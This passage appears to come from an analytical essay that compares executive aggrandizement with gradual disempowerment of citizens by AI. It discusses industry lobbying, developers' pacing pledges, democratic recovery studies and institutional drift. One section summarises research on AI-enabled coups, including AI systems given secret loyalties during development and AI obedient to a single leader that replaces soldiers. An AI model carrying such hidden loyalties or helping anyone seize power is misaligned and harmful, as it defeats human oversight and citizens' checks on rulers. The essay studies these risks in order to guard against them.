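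The networks may have expected this. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but in late October Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. An industry that avoids close races has far less electoral power than Erdoğan, who could change the courts because his party kept winning elections.

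Some AI money also went to supporters of regulation. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The equivalent in Venezuela would have been part of Chávez's coalition funding the opposition's campaign.

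### How much choice does a developer have?

Developers often argue that competition leaves them little choice. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War gives this argument some support. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, the department cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to drop its limit on autonomous weapons, and eventually signed one with OpenAI that allows such weapons.

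But the refusal didn't ruin Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September the company was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A developer can evidently refuse some things and still prosper, even if a rival then does them instead.

Competition is also a weaker excuse for a few companies than for many. In the earlier example of a thousand competing firms, each firm gained 10 by delegating and caused damage of 50, of which it bore only 0.05. With four firms, each would bear 12.5, which is more than it gained, so each would do better not to delegate, whatever the others did. Real developers share the damage with everyone else in the world, so they still have a reason to delegate. But four companies can watch one another and bargain much more easily than a thousand can.

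Developers also hold no public office. The Turkish government could change who appointed judges, while OpenAI can only ask legislators to change the law. Officials can also still overrule the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

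However, voters can't remove the head of a company. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. This looks more like executive aggrandizement than anything in the election figures, because a leader with enthusiastic supporters outlasted the people who were supposed to be able to remove him.

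### Firms that want lower costs

Most firms that automate have nothing to do with super PACs. Suppose an insurer with 200 claims handlers buys AI and keeps only 40 of them. The insurer has power over its staff and customers, and it gains from the change. It also weakens a check on that power, because the handlers could go on strike, report misconduct to a regulator or refuse to apply an unfair rule, and 160 of them no longer can. But the insurer probably bought the AI just to save on wages.

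Some employers do automate to escape a check on their power. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company moved the printing of its British newspapers, including *The Times*, to a computerised plant at Wapping in east London, and dismissed more than five thousand striking print workers. The print unions could stop an edition from being printed, and Murdoch wanted to end that power. As an employer, his company met all four criteria.

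Even so, the publisher escaped only checks on how it ran its own newspapers. If a thousand insurers each dismiss most of their claims handlers, no insurer gains any control over a court or an election. Insurers may later acquire political aims, but they don't need such aims to replace their staff.

### A venture capitalist and a retired nurse

Investors are hard to classify as a group. Andreessen and Horowitz have power over the companies they fund, and strict rules could make those companies less valuable. They have tried to prevent such rules, and their intention is fairly clear, since Leading the Future campaigns openly for lighter regulation. In a campaign filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $25 million in the first three months of the year, and Axios found that all of it came from venture capital.

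A retired nurse with a pension is also an investor. Kulveit and colleagues expect capital to flow to businesses that rely on AI, because they can grow more cheaply than businesses that rely on people. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), investors' hopes for AI already support roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market, so the nurse's fund probably owns some of these shares. If a state drops its AI law and the shares rise as a result, she gains from the removal of a check she may never have heard of.

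### Companies that asked for limits

In 2026 some developers asked for checks on themselves, which neither an aggrandizer nor a company simply following the market would be likely to do. On 28 July their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. By the next day 1,171 people had signed, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

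John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because he thought it would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. The miners and teachers in the earlier example lacked this kind of common knowledge.

But Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, so it wasn't a staff revolt. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted ways to coordinate in future and did not yet call for a slowdown.

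Amodei did call for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published on 12 September. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on its risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for binding legislation:

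- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model (one of the most capable) or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
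- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

Amodei also disagrees with Leading the Future about state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the new rules. It would be strange for an aggrandizing leader to ask for stronger checks on his own power, so Amodei's position fits the model poorly.

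Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and give the company time to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each record-breaking model before using it in research on making AI more capable.

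OpenAI's Brockman is harder to classify than Amodei. The day Amodei's second essay came out, Brockman and Altman published a memo arguing for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the two wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Yet Brockman and his wife are among the largest donors to a network that fights stricter regulation. These positions are consistent if he wants national limits on the most advanced AI but no state AI laws, though the memo and the campaign filings, read separately, give very different impressions of him.

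### Restraint or a bid for advantage?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Capture usually means that an industry controls the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that the biggest developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it, and a start-up with $25 million would spend 80 per cent. If the start-up closed, the big company would gain from a rule that it also has to obey.

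How far this is true depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's principles are for frontier AI, so a start-up that adapts a small model for dentists could be exempt, but a company trying to catch up with Anthropic could not.

Some supporters of regulation are suspicious of AI companies too. Noah argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that those concerns didn't lead Amodei to delay Anthropic's share sale.

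The economist Bruce Yandle described the underlying problem in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, because the legal shops had to close. An observer couldn't tell from a person's support alone which motive they had, and a chief executive can easily have both.

Outsiders can infer that a developer is sincere from its restraint only if the restraint costs more than an insincere developer would accept. Suppose a delay would improve any developer's reputation by an amount worth $300 million, and a sincere developer also values the extra safety at $400 million. Both kinds of developer would choose a delay that costs $200 million, but only a sincere one would choose a delay that costs $500 million. Polish voters had similar trouble inferring the motive behind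 a court reform, because it suited both an anti-communist and an autocrat.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, stresses that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The small figure doesn't prove that the delay was an empty gesture, because it measures how much time everyone else gains. Anthropic's own loss could be much larger, such as six weeks of sales of a new model.

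The waiting periods would achieve more. Lifland expects a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

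It also helps to know whether a company supported the same rules when it was behind. Anthropic is now ahead, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would keep it there. But Amodei was already asking senators to regulate AI in July 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI. This counts somewhat in his favour, although a company that is behind can gain from slowing the leader.

Outsiders can't easily verify a voluntary delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time on other work anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Karpf adds that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can punish the banks. Nobody can punish Anthropic for ending its delay early. Amodei's proposals would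 change this if they became law, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

If such a law passes, the regulator's record should be better evidence of whether it has been captured than Amodei's motives are. Whether he asked for the regulator sincerely or out of self-interest, it would look captured if it blocked small rivals every year and never acted against Anthropic. It would be a real check on the company if it could block Anthropic's models and sometimes did.

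### Who meets the criteria?

| Actor | Has power over others? | Removes a check on it? | Gains? | Means to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes | Some try to, while others ask for new checks | Yes, if regulation weakens | Some do |
| Firms that automate their own work | Yes, over staff and customers | Often, as a side effect | Yes | Rarely |
| Leading the Future's main donors | Yes, mostly through companies they run or fund | They try to | Yes, if they succeed | Yes |
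| Other investors | Very little individually | No | Yes, if share prices rise | No |

Leading the Future's main donors come closest to being aggrandizers. They are trying to weaken checks on an industry they have a large stake in, though with little success so far. Developers as a group are not aggrandizers, because Anthropic has paid to strengthen some of the checks that OpenAI's president has paid to weaken. Most firms that automate their own work are not aggrandizers either, although a few, like Murdoch's, do act that way towards their own staff.

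People could lose a check even if nobody met all four criteria. Suppose a state requires a person to review every insurance claim that software rejects, and Leading the Future's donors persuade Congress to override the law. A developer that has stayed out of politics then sells its software to an insurer that never lobbied against the law. The insurer dismisses its reviewers, and the nurse's pension fund goes up in value. The donors meant to remove the check, but the power over people making claims belonged to the insurer, which had no part in removing it.

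With the work divided like this, removing one actor would achieve less than defeating Chávez at an election would have. If the insurer hadn't bought the software, its competitors would have, and other rich people dislike regulation as much as the donors do. But nobody can plan the whole sequence, as Chávez and his allies could. The donors need help from people who want other things, and Public First spends money to stop the donors.

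The donors' part is also much easier to oppose than the insurer's. Congress would have to vote on overriding the state law, so opponents would know when the decision was being made and which members supported it. They might well win, but the insurer could then comply with the state law by keeping a few reviewers to sign whatever the software recommended.

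## Do citizens keep the means to undo the loss?

Voters who failed to stop a leader from packing a court can still hope to remove the leader later and repair the court. Voters remove such leaders fairly often, but repairing the damage is much harder. Repair might be harder still after gradual disempowerment, because people could lose the leverage it requires.

### How often democracies recover

Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, counted twenty-five countries where democracy had eroded gradually at some point since 1990. They looked for continuous declines in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, that lasted at least five years and totaled at least 0.1. To exclude coups, they left out any decline faster than 0.084 in a year, the average yearly fall that coups have caused. They counted a country as recovered if it returned to its original score.

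| Status in April 2026 | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still eroding | 9 | Hungary, Mexico |
| Began to improve, then eroded again | 6 | Bolivia, Serbia |
| Only recently began to improve | 6 | Botswana, the Philippines |
| Back at the original level | 4 | Poland, Sri Lanka |

Only Sri Lanka had kept its recovery going for more than five years. (The totals may be off by one, because the table that the Carnegie Endowment published with the study lists ten continuing declines.)

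Later that month, Hungary's voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. If Hungary now counts as improving, democracy is still eroding in eight countries and has only recently begun to recover in seven. But Andrej Babiš, under whom Czech democracy had declined, returned to office after the 2025 election. American forces, not Venezuelan voters, removed Venezuela's authoritarian president, Nicolás Maduro. By June, *Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) was describing the recoveries in Poland and Guatemala as uncertain.

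### Leaders who lost elections they had tilted

Corrales and Stokes (2026) are more hopeful in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*. They studied 27 cases of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without establishing a full autocracy, and in 15 of those 20, the successor stopped or began to reverse the erosion. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became consolidated authoritarian states.

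The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Corrales and Stokes ask whether the leader left and the successor behaved better, while Somer and McCoy ask whether the country regained what it had lost. Polish voters removed the government led by Law and Justice in 2023, so Corrales and Stokes count Poland as a success. But in 2025 Poles elected a president who supports Law and Justice, and he has obstructed many of the new government's attempts to repair the courts.

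Most of the leaders left office because of elections or term limits. Six lost when they ran again, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia, and six others reached term limits. Protests between elections rarely removed anyone, though Ukraine's president fled in 2014 after months of protests. Impeachment seldom worked, partly because a leader's own party usually controls the legislature.

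Corrales and Stokes found that turnout surged in all six elections that leaders lost. Cheating usually gives the government a limited advantage, which enough new voters can overcome. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 adults normally vote, 330 for the ruling party and 270 against it, and officials add 20 false votes. If another 200 people turn out and three-quarters of them oppose the ruling party, it loses 420 to 400.

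Javier Corrales told Gultasli, in *Prof. Corrales*, that aspiring autocrats probably put more deliberate effort into demoralising the opposition than into repressing it. Voters who think the result is fixed stay at home. He also thinks opposition parties typically argue about strategy and run rival candidates, even when they face a common enemy. He accepts that some elections are too unfair for the opposition to win, but thinks opponents tend to give up long before elections become that unfair.

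Hungary shows how much an election victory can achieve. Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to build a system that would outlast its time in office. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, also won a two-thirds majority, which gives him great influence over the constitution and the state. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, reports that the government has closed an office that Orbán's party used to intimidate civic groups and set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) attributes the speed of change to the constitutional majority and high public trust. Even so, Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than defeating Orbán. For example, much of the old government's corruption was legal, so prosecutors may struggle to recover the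 money.

Magyar could undo so much because Orbán had concentrated power in offices that the winner of an election takes over. Winning an election doesn't restore influence that people have handed to AI in the same way. A new mayor could cancel the housing department's software contract in a day, but if the last experienced caseworker left ten years ago, the department may have nobody who can decide a difficult application or train others to do it. This could happen even if the old mayor left office willingly.

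### Why a defeated leader leaves

An election can remove a ruler partly because people can refuse to work for one who loses and won't leave. A ruler who expects them to refuse will usually leave without a fight.

A simple example shows how automation could change the ruler's choice. Suppose staying in office after losing is worth 30 to the ruler, and the state needs work worth 100, some done by people and the rest by AI. If a share of the people refuse to work, the ruler loses that share of what people contribute. When people do 90 per cent of the work and half of them refuse, the ruler loses 45 and is better off leaving.

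| Share of the state's work that people do | Share of people who must refuse to make the ruler leave |
|---|---|
| 90% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 30% | Everyone |
| 20% | Impossible, even if everyone refuses |

Citizens would therefore find it harder to coordinate long before they became useless to the state. A ruler with the firm support of 30 per cent of the people is safe once more than 70 per cent would have to stop working to put the state in serious trouble, which happens when people do less than about 43 per cent of the work. The state would still be in serious trouble then if everyone stopped working, but the ruler knows that his or her supporters would continue.

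The example treats all workers as equally important, and they aren't. A few thousand people who maintain power stations and data centres could have far more leverage than a million office workers. But a ruler can afford to pay a few thousand people extremely well, and can watch them closely.

Pensioners are a better objection, because they do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and compete for their votes. People can evidently keep political influence after the state stops needing their labour. But pensioners vote in countries where most other adults still work, and where a government that cancelled an election would have to worry about how its soldiers and taxpayers would react. No country has yet held elections with everybody in the pensioners' position.

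### What oil money does to democracy

Oil-rich rentier states come closest to a real test of this question. The Georgetown University essay *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that oil revenue pays for the police and for benefits that keep the public quiet, while an industry with few workers leaves a country without the middle class that might demand a say in government. The essay predicts that AI will have similar effects. It also argues that AI threatens middle-class jobs more than working-class ones, because the salaries are higher and desk work is easier to automate.

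Much of the evidence comes from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after controlling for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments tax lightly and spend generously, they can afford strong security forces, and oil economies don't create the kinds of jobs that help people organise.

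Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) disputes the claim that natural resources make countries less democratic. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show that oil prevented Saudi democracy, because Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using records that go back as far as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found no such effect overall, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

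Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record obscures a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in many poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and kept far more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

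If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who gets the money. This matters for AI because its profits now go mainly to private companies. A government that lived on taxes from four AI companies would need its citizens less but would have to keep those companies happy. It would look more like an oil state if it took over the companies or their profits.

The dispute also leaves a gap in the evidence about established democracies. Andersen and Ross's finding is about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, while the leading AI companies outside China are in a long-established democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. So oil offers only weak support for the fear that a rich democracy would decay once it no longer needed its people's taxes.

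Even harsh oil states have needed their people for more than taxes, just as Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and courts. In 1978 the Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and one of the best-equipped armies in the region, but oil workers went on strike and exports collapsed. Soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, ending the monarchy. An oil state can manage without its citizens' taxes, but a state that relied on AI for its revenue, administration and security could also manage without oil workers and conscripts. Comparisons with rentier states may therefore make the danger look smaller than it is.

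*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* is more optimistic about what citizens could still do. It suggests they could boycott companies that help with surveillance, sell their shares in them, and vote for limits on AI. Boycotts work on companies that need customers, but people without an income have no spending to withhold, and boycotts would have less effect if AI firms traded mostly with one another. One of the essay's own examples also gives less reason for optimism. It cites the political scientist Eva Bellin, who argues that democracy took hold in Tunisia after the Arab Spring, but not in Egypt, because Tunisia had a large and independent trade union federation. The federation's power came from its members' ability to stop work.

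### Soldiers who drag their feet

Aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment become more alike if an elected leader uses AI to depend less on people. Such a leader is still an ordinary aggrandizer, an identifiable person with a motive, but lacks the dependence on others that has brought many aggrandizers down.

South Korea shows how much this weakness can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed over fences to get in, and within three hours 190 of them had voted unanimously to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next April, it credited citizens who had resisted, as well as soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The soldiers could help stop him by acting slowly, without having to mutiny.

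Software wouldn't drag its feet unless someone had designed it to. Autonomous vehicles and drones could also watch or disperse a crowd with far fewer people involved, and *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* notes that China has invested in police robots. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the general problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many people to help or at least stand aside. They argue that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary, for three main reasons:

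- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone with access to the systems during development could give them a secret loyalty that others failed to detect.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Like a president, a military commander or the head of an AI company might be able to exploit these dangers. Davidson and colleagues also think the danger is avoidable, for instance if developers build AI that follows the law and won't help anyone take power illegally. Such an AI soldier could be more reliable than a frightened conscript. But an aggrandizer will want to be the one who decides what the AI treats as lawful.

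A coup is sudden and illegal, but the preparations for an AI-enabled one could look just like executive aggrandizement. For example, a defence ministry might buy drones one year, cut recruitment the next, and then move control of the drones from a committee to the president's office to save time in an emergency. Each decision would be legal and have a respectable reason, but by the time anyone attempts a coup, it may be too late to stop it.

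Delay makes this worse. Aspiring autocrats in Corrales and Stokes' cases spent an average of nine years in office, so voters who removed them often took a long time to do it. Suppose people do 90 per cent of the state's work when an aggrandizer is first elected, and their share falls by 7 percentage points a year, reaching 27 per cent after nine years. In the example above, a third of the people could have forced the leader to accept defeat at the start. After nine years even a universal strike would fail, so the opposition could win by a landslide and be unable to enforce the result.

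### Who decides which AI the public can use?

The United States in 2026 is an early case of an executive gaining power over AI itself. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden weaknesses in software on its own. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release, but disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the arrangement as voluntary access for up to 30 days and a win for people who want AI to develop quickly.

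Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. Officials finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish them.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. No company has to take part, but every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is progressive and opposes Trump on most things, so its alarm isn't surprising, but *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It was published by the Foundation for American Innovation, which is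 more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, and its writer had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

Some commentators do not object to the government having such a power. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order built useful foundations and should have made the reviews compulsory. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called the order a good start that needed stronger policy. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but calls what happened in June arbitrary and suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic over their dispute about military uses. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

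As with Poland's court reform, the motive is hard to infer from the act alone. An administration worried about cyberattacks and one that wanted to reward friendly companies could both have withdrawn Mythos. Publishing the rules would make it easier to tell the two apart, because outsiders could check whether officials had applied them equally to Anthropic and its rivals. The administration may have security reasons to keep some of the framework secret, but those reasons are less convincing for basic facts. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

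Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider way of governing, in which the president relies on broad discretion and avoids the normal rulemaking process. This is close to Bermeo's description of aggrandizement. The executive took over a decision that had belonged to private companies, using existing powers and informal requests that gave Congress nothing to vote on. Each step also made the next one easier. OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic.

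Control over model releases could also help an executive escape other checks. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. In the other, it holds back one company's model so that a competitor in which the president's family has invested can release its own first. A government that could decide who gets the best AI could also keep it for itself, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one route to a coup.

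For now, Americans can oppose this in the usual ways. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). These opponents knew whom to sue and what to ask for, but people who have slowly lost influence to many firms do not.

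They haven't yet succeeded. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but by early November it was declining to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Protect Democracy can ask a judge to order the government to release them. The order would go to officials who could search the files and might lose their jobs or go to prison if they refused.

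## Which other models fit better?

A model built around an ambitious leader may not fit gradual disempowerment well, because there may be no equivalent of the federal offices that Protect Democracy sued. Political scientists and safety researchers have described other ways for institutions to stop protecting people. Elites may share power among themselves, or circumstances may change while the rules stay the same. Ordinary pressure to save time and money can reduce safety margins, and governments can accommodate businesses before anyone asks them to.

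### Elites who take turns

Scholars of democratic backsliding don't attribute all of it to leaders who gather power for themselves. In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues found three routes to executive aggrandizement in fifteen case studies. A leader can control the legislature through a disciplined party, as Orbán did in Hungary. A leader without a majority can appeal to voters in referendums, as Chávez did at first, or bypass other institutions, as Kais Saied did when he closed Tunisia's parliament in 2021. The paper also describes elite collusion, which can erode democracy without concentrating power in the executive.

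Colluding politicians from different parties divide the important offices, share the profits and protect one another from prosecution. Presidents still lose elections, but a defeated leader may join the winner's coalition, so the same politicians can stay in power after voters replace the president. Collusion is easiest where parties are weak and depend on individual leaders, and where civil society is too divided to hold politicians to account.

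In Guatemala, a loose coalition of elites weakened democracy largely to protect its members from corruption charges. It kept the major opposition parties out of the 2023 presidential election, and its members then felt safe enough to run against one another. Bernardo Arévalo, a little-known anti-corruption candidate, united the opposition and won. The coalition tried to overturn the result, but mass protests and foreign pressure stopped it.

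With AI, collusion might mean that the main parties take turns in office while depending on the same few companies for money and software. Tenants could vote out one city council after another and still face the same ranking system. Leading the Future's separate affiliates for Democrats and Republicans match this pattern. The rest of the industry matches it less well, since some of its money has gone to the rival network Public First.

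Colluders also know what they are protecting. Guatemala's politicians wanted to stay out of prison. If a hundred cities buy the same software because it is cheap, they have made no bargain with anyone, but their residents could still lose influence.

Collusion can even protect term limits, because politicians who expect a turn in office don't want a president for life. In Indonesia, the parties that shared power under President Joko Widodo upheld the two-term limit. But this restraint failed in Nicaragua, where Daniel Ortega split the conservatives, won the presidency in 2006 with 38 per cent of the vote, and later took control of the courts, the legislature and the police. Elites restrain one another only while each has something the others need, such as loyal voters or officials. If AI made those less valuable, some of the colluders could lose their influence too.

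### Old rules in new circumstances

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, asked why Americans had become less protected against hardship although most of their social programmes had survived. His main answer was drift, in which changing circumstances alter what an institution does while its formal rules stay the same. For example, Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and then left it alone. By 2024, inflation had reduced what it could buy by almost a third.

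The designers of America's older social programmes assumed that most families lived on a husband's steady wage. From the 1970s, less-skilled men earned less and lost their jobs more often, more couples divorced, and more parents raised children alone. The programmes mostly kept paying what the law promised, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks that could ruin a family.

Hacker argues that much of this was deliberate, though some was inadvertent. Opponents of the welfare state couldn't repeal popular programmes, so they stopped Congress from updating them. For example, a little-noticed clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to keep Congress from changing the clause, which was much easier than winning a new law.

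Drift could weaken a rule about AI in the same way. Suppose a city council requires an official to approve every refusal of social housing. At first, an official handles 10 files in an eight-hour day, spending 48 minutes on each. Ten years later, the rule's wording is the same, but software prepares the files and the official handles 240 a day, spending two minutes on each.

Constitutional rules could drift too. England's Bill of Rights required Parliament's consent for taxes, which gave Parliament leverage over the monarch because the monarch needed the money and most of it had to come from the monarch's subjects. If states come to rely less on citizens' taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, Parliament's consent would still be necessary, but citizens would have less leverage.

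Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, place drift among four types of slow change.

| Type | What happens to the rules | A possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Parliament repeals the rule that only judges may pass sentence |
| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones | A city offers instant AI decisions as well as hearings, and few people still ask for a hearing |
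| Drift | The rules stay the same, but circumstances change their effect | An official must approve every refusal but has two minutes for each |
| Conversion | People use the same rules for a new purpose | A ministry uses its power to consult experts to hand decisions to AI |

Hacker agrees with Mahoney and Thelen that drift is likely where opponents can easily block new laws, but they disagree about which rules are most vulnerable. Hacker expects drift where officials have little discretion, because officials with more freedom could adapt the policy to new purposes. Mahoney and Thelen expect it where officials have a lot of discretion, because they can then neglect a rule without openly breaking it. The housing example supports Mahoney and Thelen, since the word "approve" in a rule leaves the official free to approve carelessly. Hacker's version fits the Bill of Rights better, because the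 Bill's rule on taxes is strict but could still lose much of its force.

Mahoney and Thelen also accept that an institution can change in ways that nobody fighting over it wanted. They describe "parasitic" actors, who weaken an institution they depend on. In Kenya, fraudsters sold forged land documents, which worked only because buyers trusted genuine ones, and each fraud made that trust harder to sustain. A firm that stops training junior accountants and hires experienced ones from its rivals is in a similar position, because it still needs the profession to produce experts but no longer helps to produce them.

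But people who lose from drift often fight back. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) follows four American cases: labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. As each policy moved further from its purpose, old groups had to adapt and new ones formed to demand a remedy. In health care and welfare, Congress eventually passed major legislation. Voters rarely led these efforts, partly because they would have had to compare what happened with what an updated law would have done. Politicians and organised groups usually had to make that comparison for them.

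The labour law case is more worrying. Unions represented about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s and represent about 6 per cent now, while the basic law on organising has changed little since 1959. Unions needed members to win a better law, but they were losing members partly for lack of that law. Most groups harmed by drift keep more of their political strength. Gradual disempowerment would put almost everyone in the unions' position, an outcome the general theory of drift doesn't predict.

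### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that such an error explains little on its own. In the Zeebrugge case, managers had moved the ship to a port whose berth didn't suit it, so the crew had to change how they docked, and managers also pressed crews to leave quickly. Other people had allowed too many passengers, overloaded lorries and extra equipment on board, which made the ship less stable. Staff in separate departments made these decisions while trying to do their own jobs cheaply, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen's argument implies that something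 else would probably have caused an accident later even if the crewman had woken up.

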